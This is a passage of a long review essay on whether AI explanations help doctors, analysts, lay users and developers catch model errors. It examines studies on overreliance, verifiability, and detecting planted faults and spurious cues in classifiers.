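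Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because wrong advice changed their accuracy by only about 2 points. Accuracy is a poor measure of resilience here because the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall far. A doctor who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has also been misled, but their accuracy stays the same. A better measure would be how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

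The doctors also made limited use of good advice. With AI, their leading diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, but it would have been right about 80% of the time if they had copied the AI. Counting all three of their diagnoses, they were right about 60% of the time. They may therefore have seemed to resist wrong advice partly because they resisted advice in general.

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to compare levels of expertise more fairly. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, after adjusting for other differences. It was also lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

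These results suggest that expertise helps, but the label does not separate deference from lack of skill. Take a doctor who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time. The chance that this doctor misses both of two images on which the AI is wrong is

(1 − 0.115)² ≈ 0.78

So someone who always ignored the AI could easily count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before seeing the AI (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). People with less skill are more likely to misjudge the images used to define the label, so the definition itself creates part of this gap.

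Specialists have benefited somewhat from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanomas with an AI's predictions and then with explanations as well. Their average balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Explanations improved the performance of 34 dermatologists, worsened that of 20 and made no difference for 22.

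In that study, however, "balanced accuracy" is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles, rather than on right and wrong predictions. In the 100-case example, suppose half of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones concern melanomas, and users respond to the AI's predictions in the same way for melanomas and moles. This version of balanced accuracy would then rise from 70% to 77% while the error-catching rate fell by half. The dermatologists' improvement is evidence that the explanations helped their diagnoses, but it does not show that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors. Another melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but neither measures error-catching.

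### Accurate text beside a wrong diagnosis

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied how an explanation's factual accuracy affects its readers. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. The AI was correct on 70% of the cases. Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation was correct.

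Kayser and colleagues found similar accuracy across the four conditions overall. But when the AI was wrong, people with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.

People were misled most when the AI's finding was wrong but its explanation was comparatively accurate. They were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanation received a high rating. As with the irregular mole, correct details can support a wrong conclusion, so checking an explanation for factual errors is not enough to make it safe.

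Kayser and colleagues found that explanations helped when good explanations came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice. In these cases, people who saw both text and a heat map were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text. When explanation quality did not match the advice in this way, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. A user can't tell in advance which kind of case they have. The net effect in a hospital would depend on how often each kind occurs, and the mix there may differ from the study's, because the researchers selected cases to include explanations of every quality.

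Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least, even though the written explanations were worse for catching errors. On average, they believed the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the same classifier made both sets of predictions.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a more favourable result for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each in their own words, given a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step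 reasoning.

The table shows how often the AI's leading diagnosis was right, how many percentage points the radiologists gained, and how often they followed the AI. It gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported separate rates for correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | AI right | Gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
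| Five possibilities | 65% | +2.5 | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the single diagnosis, and this difference was also significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

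The last column does not support that conclusion. Radiologists caught wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (about 70%) as with the single diagnosis (69% to 75%). They caught more with the reasoning than with the list of five, but the list made overreliance much worse than either of the other formats. Most of the visible advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from radiologists following right diagnoses somewhat more often and from the AI itself being right more often, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed some of its answers.

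Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this second advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better. When they kept only the cases where the AI's output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. However, this left fewer cases and excluded some where AI support mattered most.

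The error-catching rates are uncertain for a similar reason. The AI was wrong about five cases in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third, so the groups had different errors to catch. If the errors were easier to spot in one format than in another, the rates would differ even if the explanations had no effect. The single-diagnosis format was also not strictly prediction-only, since its outputs averaged 63 words and some included a brief justification. An experiment that attached different explanations to the same right and wrong diagnoses would avoid both problems.

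### When the prediction is a number

Some predictions, such as estimates of a fetus's age, can be wrong by a little or a lot. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), asked nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages: without AI, with the model's estimate, and with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that resembled the new one, so a clinician could see why the model estimated, say, 30 weeks.

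The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and then to 14.3 with explanations as well. The second fall was not statistically significant. Without the middle stage, the whole improvement of 9.2 days would have seemed to come from the explanations, when at most 1.4 days did. Even those 1.4 days could be due to practice, because the stage with explanations always came last.

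Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by comparing the model's estimate with the clinician's own, so they did not have to draw a line between right and wrong estimates. Clinicians behaved appropriately if they relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own, or didn't when it was further away. By this measure, they behaved appropriately 65.8% of the time with the estimate alone and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant difference. With explanations, they wrongly ignored the model more than twice as often as they wrongly relied on it.

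Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit.

Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.74 between the rating and the fall in error. With only ten clinicians, this is weak evidence that people can judge whether an explanation is helping them. In Hase and Bansal's simulation test, ratings did not predict whether a reader would get the next answer right.

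### How a simplified study can overstate the benefit

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on online fraud under more realistic conditions and reached a different conclusion. In both experiments, the same three professional analysts reviewed real orders from an online shop, with help from a model that scored each order's risk of fraud. The earlier researchers had reported that explanations made the analysts more accurate.

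Amarasinghe and colleagues identified several ways in which that experiment differed from the analysts' real job:

- **Share of fraud.** Half of the orders in the earlier experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that analysts normally review.
- **Choices.** Analysts could only approve or decline an order. In their job, they can also pass it to a senior colleague.
- **Measure of success.** The earlier researchers counted every mistake equally, whatever the value of the order.

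The new experiment restored the real conditions and measured success in money. The researchers assumed that blocking a legitimate order costs the shop 0.8 times the order's value, because the customer may pay another way or leave for good, and that approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the total cost of mistakes as a percentage of what the shop would earn if every decision were right.

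Two placebo conditions, each covering 500 orders, tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. In one, the system highlighted features of the order at random. In the other, it highlighted irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Dollar regret | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
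| Details and risk score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations significantly improved any measure further, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per order. Random or irrelevant explanations produced results similar to those of real ones.

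Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy and also the highest dollar regret. They approved more orders, which was usually correct because most orders were legitimate. An analyst who approved everything would be about 85% accurate and catch no fraud. The differences in regret could be due to chance, but they show how more accurate decisions can still lose the shop more money.

The new measure of success cannot be the only reason for the different conclusion, because the explanations didn't improve simple accuracy either. The share of fraud, the option to escalate, the larger sample and chance could each have contributed, and the experiment changed the first three together. The fixed order of the conditions also weakens the experiment. The analysts saw TreeSHAP before the other explanations and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations along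 the way.

The model gave analysts a score rather than a verdict they could reject, so the experiment does not strictly measure how often they caught its errors. The nearest equivalent is the column for fraud caught, where the figures are lower in every condition with explanations than with the score alone. But each condition had about 75 fraudulent orders, so a gap of ten percentage points is only seven or eight orders.

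The analysts said they were sure of a decision more often with real explanations than with the score alone, by over 10 percentage points, but their decisions were no better.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the tests of language-model explanations by Xu, Spitzer and their colleagues.

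Three of the newer experiments follow the same pattern, with an AI that was better than its users.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people telling melanomas from moles (accuracy) | 69.7% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Physicians naming a skin disease (accuracy) | 11.5% | 33.0% | about 80% |
| Clinicians estimating fetal age (average error) | 23.5 days | 14.3 days | 9.4 days |

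In each case, the AI made people more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its answers. The lay people, who chose between two answers, must therefore have rejected more right predictions than wrong ones. If an explanation led such users to accept every prediction, their overall accuracy would rise, but they would catch none of the AI's mistakes. Hospitals and companies that keep a person in the process to catch those mistakes need to measure the share that person catches, because the explanations that produce the highest overall accuracy can be the ones that help least with catching mistakes.

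## Which explanations make errors easier to catch?

In many experiments so far, explanations made people more willing to accept a model's answer but gave them no way to check whether it was right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is why explanations often fail to improve people's decisions. They hypothesize that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check.

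### The cost of checking

Suppose an AI tells someone that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, they can only check this by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the route, they can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less effort. A route that crosses no walls proves that the maze has a way out. If the route does cross a wall, the maze may still have a different way out.

Most explanations in user studies offer no such check. In the loan model, a loan officer can't tell from a SHAP value of 0.25 for the missed payment whether the applicant would have repaid. A link to the payment record would let the officer check whether the applicant missed a payment, which could catch a mistake in the data. But no explanation lets anyone verify a prediction about what a person will do next year.

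Fok and Weld describe two other obstacles. A model can give a wrong answer for a believable reason, as with the asymmetrical but benign mole in the dermatology experiments. It can also give a right answer for a bad reason, and a user who notices the bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

If the hypothesis is correct, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. For example, an AI could guess the exit of a maze and then draw a route to it. The route would misrepresent how the AI got its answer, but it would be as easy to check as a faithful one.

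Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer. In all five where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the prediction with a confidence score worked too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were out. A stronger test would vary how much effort checking takes and measure the effect.

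### Large mazes and ambiguous biographies

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test, run in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall.

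Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance on large mazes (50 × 50 squares) but had no clear effect on small and medium ones (10 × 10 and 25 × 25). Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help at any size, presumably because following them was about as much work as solving the maze. The clearest display changed the colour of the route where it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw it, and each was shown about three wrong answers, so the true rate of overreliance could still be 6% or more.

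Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results in terms of costs and benefits. In a simple version of their argument, checking is worthwhile if

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of checking

One experiment varied the value of checking the AI's answers by paying people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong about one maze in five, a perfect check is worth 0.2 cents per maze at the 1-cent rate and 10 cents at the 50-cent rate. People relied on wrong answers less when the pay was higher. In another experiment, participants were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for help that came with a highlighted route than for help that came with written directions.

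These experiments show that an explanation can help people catch errors, but the conditions were unusually good because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. In practice, a wrong diagnosis may come with a list of accurate observations. Vasconcelos acknowledges in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few ways to produce explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

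An experiment with highlighted text seems to show the opposite, that explanations help on easy decisions but not on hard ones. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the model got wrong.

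The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The difficulty score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. On easy biographies, people shown highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people without them. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared for the hardest biographies.

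The two results are compatible because "hard" means something different in each. A hard maze is large and takes a long time to search, but anyone can recognise a valid route. A hard biography could describe either a physician or a surgeon, and highlighting a word like "patients" doesn't show which. Highlights can make checking easier only for readers who can recognise a right answer, so they helped most on the biographies that people already found easiest to classify.

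The evidence from the biographies is fairly weak. The benefit changed with difficulty to a statistically significant degree when measured by how often people agreed with the wrong prediction (p = 0.039), but not when measured by how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). Fok and Weld's hypothesis could also fit any result if researchers decide how much effort an explanation took to check only after seeing whether it worked.

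### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually give reasons with their answers. These reasons are arguments that the answer is correct, not descriptions of how the model reached it, though many users treat them as both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reasons, or links to sources, help people spot wrong answers.

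Each of 308 participants saw eight factual questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
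|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, as they should if they make answers easier to check. Adding an explanation to the sources raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong, which removed most of the sources' gain in error-catching. With a fairly accurate model, adding the explanation would therefore raise overall accuracy even though users caught fewer errors, as with the texts in the dermatology experiment.

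Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when they had none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that invented or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

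Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People rejected the wrong answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it didn't. However, the researchers did not add these contradictions deliberately, and people may have been more likely to doubt the answers to those three questions anyway. If contradictions do help people catch errors, a model's wrong answers will be harder to catch when its explanations for them are more consistent.

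### Arguments for and against an answer

Another way to expose an error is to show the case against an answer as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong.

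One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct (one-sided), or arguments for and against it (two-sided). A second model wrote these arguments afterwards. The rates below follow from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
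|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 48% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 42% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 53% |

Palod and colleagues' experiment is too small to support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, or about 100 judgments per group. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is therefore about 14 percentage points, and more if some people are generally more suspicious than others. The largest gap in the last column is 11 points, and the two-sided explanation beat the answer alone by about 6. Reliably detecting a 6-point difference would take over 200 people per group. Elsewhere, the paper gives the rate as 46% for both the answer alone and the reasoning trace, so the small gap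 between those two may not exist.

The evidence that one-sided explanations and traces persuade people is somewhat better, because they raised acceptance of right answers by 14 or 15 points, slightly more than the margin of error. Whether they did harm is less clear. Palod and colleagues say that both increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, because people accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

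*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations had a much larger effect in an experiment on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In the experiment, 80 university students each answered ten questions alongside predictions from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. The experiment measured recovery, the share of wrong predictions for which the student chose the correct answer instead. Recovery is stricter than the error-catching rate because it doesn't count cases where a student rejects the model's wrong answer but picks another wrong one.

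| Shown to students | Right predictions followed | Recovery from wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students followed more of the model's correct predictions and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the model alone, which scored 60%.

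One likely reason is that the explanations covered every answer choice. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each, so students could compare the case for the model's choice with what it had written about the others. In another experiment, with visual puzzles, they asked a model only for the logic behind its best choice, which left students nothing to compare. Students who saw written explanations in that experiment recovered from 16.2% of wrong predictions, the lowest rate of the four displays, although the differences between displays were not statistically significant.

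The two experiments differed in other ways too. Describing a pattern of shapes in words is harder than discussing an argument that is already in words, and the explanations came from different models. In the puzzle experiment, the displays also showed different sets of wrong predictions. A direct test would pair the same LSAT errors with explanations of either the chosen answer alone or every choice.

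The LSAT result needs repeating for other reasons. Each group had only 20 students, and no group worked without AI, so the students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations may already have been better at logic. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy. This suggests a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the recovery result is statistically significant.

If the result holds up, it complicates Fok and Weld's classification of explanations. They listed the written rationales for LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment among those that do not allow checking, but a rationale that covers every answer may be much easier to check than one that supports a single answer.

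### Measuring error verifiability

Experiments with people are too slow to run on every new model. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic measure of error verifiability, which is how well a model's written justifications help a reader judge whether its answers are right. A rater judges each answer first without the justification and then with it. The measure sorts the answers into four groups by whether the model was right and whether the rater's first judgment was right.

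| | First judgment right | First judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer wrong** | Rater rejected a wrong answer (TN) | Rater accepted a wrong answer (FP) |
| **Model's answer right** | Rater accepted a right answer (TP) | Rater rejected a right answer (FN) |

The score for each cell is the share of its answers that raters judge correctly once they have the justification. Balanced verifiability is the average of the four scores:

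v = ¼ × (v_TN + v_FP + v_TP + v_FN)

A good justification helps raters correct the mistakes in the right-hand column without leading them to make new ones in the left-hand column. The four cells have equal weight, so blind trust can't produce a high score. A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 in the two cells with right answers and 0 in the other two, so v is 0.5 however accurate the model is.

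The raters were three small language models. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 students on 40 mathematics problems and found moderate agreement, about halfway between chance and perfect. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them, so the justifications did not help them on average. The researchers let the models reason step by step for the first judgment but not for the second, because this matched the students best. A change between the two judgments may therefore come partly from the difference in reasoning and partly from the justification.

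Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that the most accurate ones were often among the least verifiable. They also followed two smaller models through training. Before one of these, Tulu 3.1 8B, was trained to write the kind of response people prefer, raters given justifications caught 71.7% of the wrong school mathematics answers they had at first accepted. Afterwards, they caught 60.2%.

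Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing hides the signs of an error. But a better model also gets the easy questions right, so its remaining wrong answers may be harder to spot regardless of the justification. Sorting answers by the first judgment only partly corrects for this, because answers in the same group can still differ in difficulty.

The researchers then rewrote justifications while keeping the answers unchanged. Making them more structured, more formal or simpler lowered the score on the school mathematics problems for all three models and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain helped little, because a model's confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

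Adding information from outside the original justification worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other responses to the same question and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. The method did not work reliably for factual questions. For those, the researchers had a stronger model check each claim and mark the errors in the text, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

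These results fit the benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since a link also gives the reader information that the model's own argument lacks. However, a practical drawback of the fact-checking method is that a user with access to a stronger model could ask it the question directly.

### Answering before seeing the model's output

A designer can also leave the explanation unchanged and make users commit to their own answer before they see the model's, so that they have something to compare it with. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this approach, called "cognitive forcing", which also includes making people wait before an explanation appears. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it reduced overreliance, but people also followed the model less often when it was right. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

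Getting users to reject more answers, right and wrong alike, is useful only if errors are common or serious. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and forcing makes users reject an extra 10% of its right answers and an extra 10% of its wrong ones. They catch two more errors but reject eight more right answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found a similar limit when they tested ways to discourage overreliance on language models. According to Palod and colleagues, these methods reduced overreliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

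In another experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students commit to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction and then an explanation. The students could change their answer after each. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation. Only their confidence rose with the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. When the student had disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, 33.7% of answers were right both before and after the explanation.

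When students had the lowest confidence in their first answer, they switched to the AI's conflicting answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% when they had the highest confidence. Switching more often when less confident protects people from a wrong prediction only if they tend to be more confident when they are right. Because every student answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

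Committing to an answer first is not enough to protect people from an AI's errors. The lay people in the dermatology experiment also judged each mole before seeing the AI's output, but persuasive texts beside wrong predictions still misled them. Fok and Weld suggest that forcing people to think may work better when explanations are easy to check. None of these experiments tested that combination.

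## Do explanations help developers and auditors find faults in a model?

Developers about to release a model and auditors examining one want to know whether anything is wrong with the model as a whole, and often don't know what to look for. Their task is broader than that of a loan officer, who reads an explanation to check one decision.

Suppose the loan model has a fault. It adds 0.4 to the score of every applicant from one branch, because the lender's past records happened to include many unpaid loans from there. An applicant from that branch with a clean file scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the model denies the loan. For applicants from other branches, the SHAP value of the branch is zero (with a reference of all zeros), which is correct. If 2% of files come from the faulty branch, the chance that 20 random files include none of them is

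0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So a developer could read 20 correct explanations and, two times in three, have no chance of seeing the fault.

Checking a model's predictions for errors may not reveal a fault. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them labels every wolf correctly as long as all the wolves in the test photographs stand in snow. The faithfulness of an explanation also matters more when looking for faults than it does for a single decision, because a developer who wants to know why an AI keeps choosing the wrong exits from mazes needs an accurate account of how it chooses.

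### Planting a known fault

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary model, so nobody can count how many of them an explanation helped to find. Researchers therefore create faults themselves:

1. Train a model on altered data, or damage it after training.
2. Check that the model really has the intended fault.
3. Produce explanations for the faulty model and for a sound one.
4. Measure whether the explanations differ in the way the fault implies, or ask people who don't know about the fault to judge the model.

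In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 feature attribution methods on a small network that told birds from dogs. To create one fault, they pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

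The maps highlighted the backgrounds, but how well depends on the standard. When the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked the whole background and nothing else, 13 methods had a similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene. The second standard is more lenient because a method's score doesn't drop for omitting parts of the background that it also omits from its map of the empty scene.

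Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with scores of 0.73 to 0.99. Even a faithful map could give this result, because it shows only where in the image the evidence is. A network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still base its answer on the dog.

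The researchers also tested networks with accidentally randomised weights, and the results resembled those of the earlier randomisation tests. In another test, they gave networks images unlike the training data. For pictures of clothing, the plain gradient's maps from a network trained on digits looked much like those from a network trained on clothing (a similarity of 0.70), although their pixel rankings were unrelated. A developer judging by eye could easily miss that the first network had not been trained on clothing.

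### What people relied on

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

Participants rejected the models with wrong labels, randomised weights or unfamiliar breeds mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median rating of 3.

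Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people failed to identify faulty models from the maps. That conclusion is a little too harsh for the background fault, where most participants said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. The maps apparently raised doubts, but not enough for participants to decide whether the model was faulty. Because every participant saw maps, the study can't show how people would have rated the models from predictions alone. The study also used dogs, a familiar subject, and the researchers acknowledge that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they know nothing about, where they couldn't recognise a wrong answer.

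### Faults the developer does not suspect

The background experiment measured whether a map would show a fault to someone who already knew where to look. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the developer doesn't know where to look. Their example is an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

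They planted three false cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue always appeared with one particular class. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and calculated

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the cue's class

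They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The table gives SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays, from which the network had to estimate the patient's stage of growth.

| Method | Faulty network, tag present: map compared with the tag alone | Sound network, tag present: map compared with the tag alone | No tag present: faulty network's map compared with the sound network's |
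|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag both for the faulty network (first column) and for the sound network, which ignored the tag. With the plain gradient, the two figures differ by only 0.09. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore learns less than they might think about whether the network uses it.

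The last column covers the engineer's situation, where none of the images she inspects has a tag. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, so its maps would not have alerted her. The other three methods gave fairly different maps, but Adebayo and colleagues still counted this as a failure to reveal the cue. Their conclusion is reasonable, because an engineer normally has no sound network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. The researchers found the blurred background hard to detect even when they knew about it.

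They also tested two other kinds of explanation, concept activation testing (TCAV) and influence functions. In TCAV, the user collects example images of a concept, such as tags, and the method estimates whether the network's score for a class rises as its internal activity moves towards that concept. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected a prediction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it can only test concepts that the user has thought of.

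Finally, 200 people rated sound and faulty dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned roughly half of them that the model might rely on false cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Shown with predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
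| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three explanations significantly lowered the faulty model's rating compared with predictions alone, but a neutral rating of 3 would probably not stop a release. The influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much.

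### Choosing the better of two models

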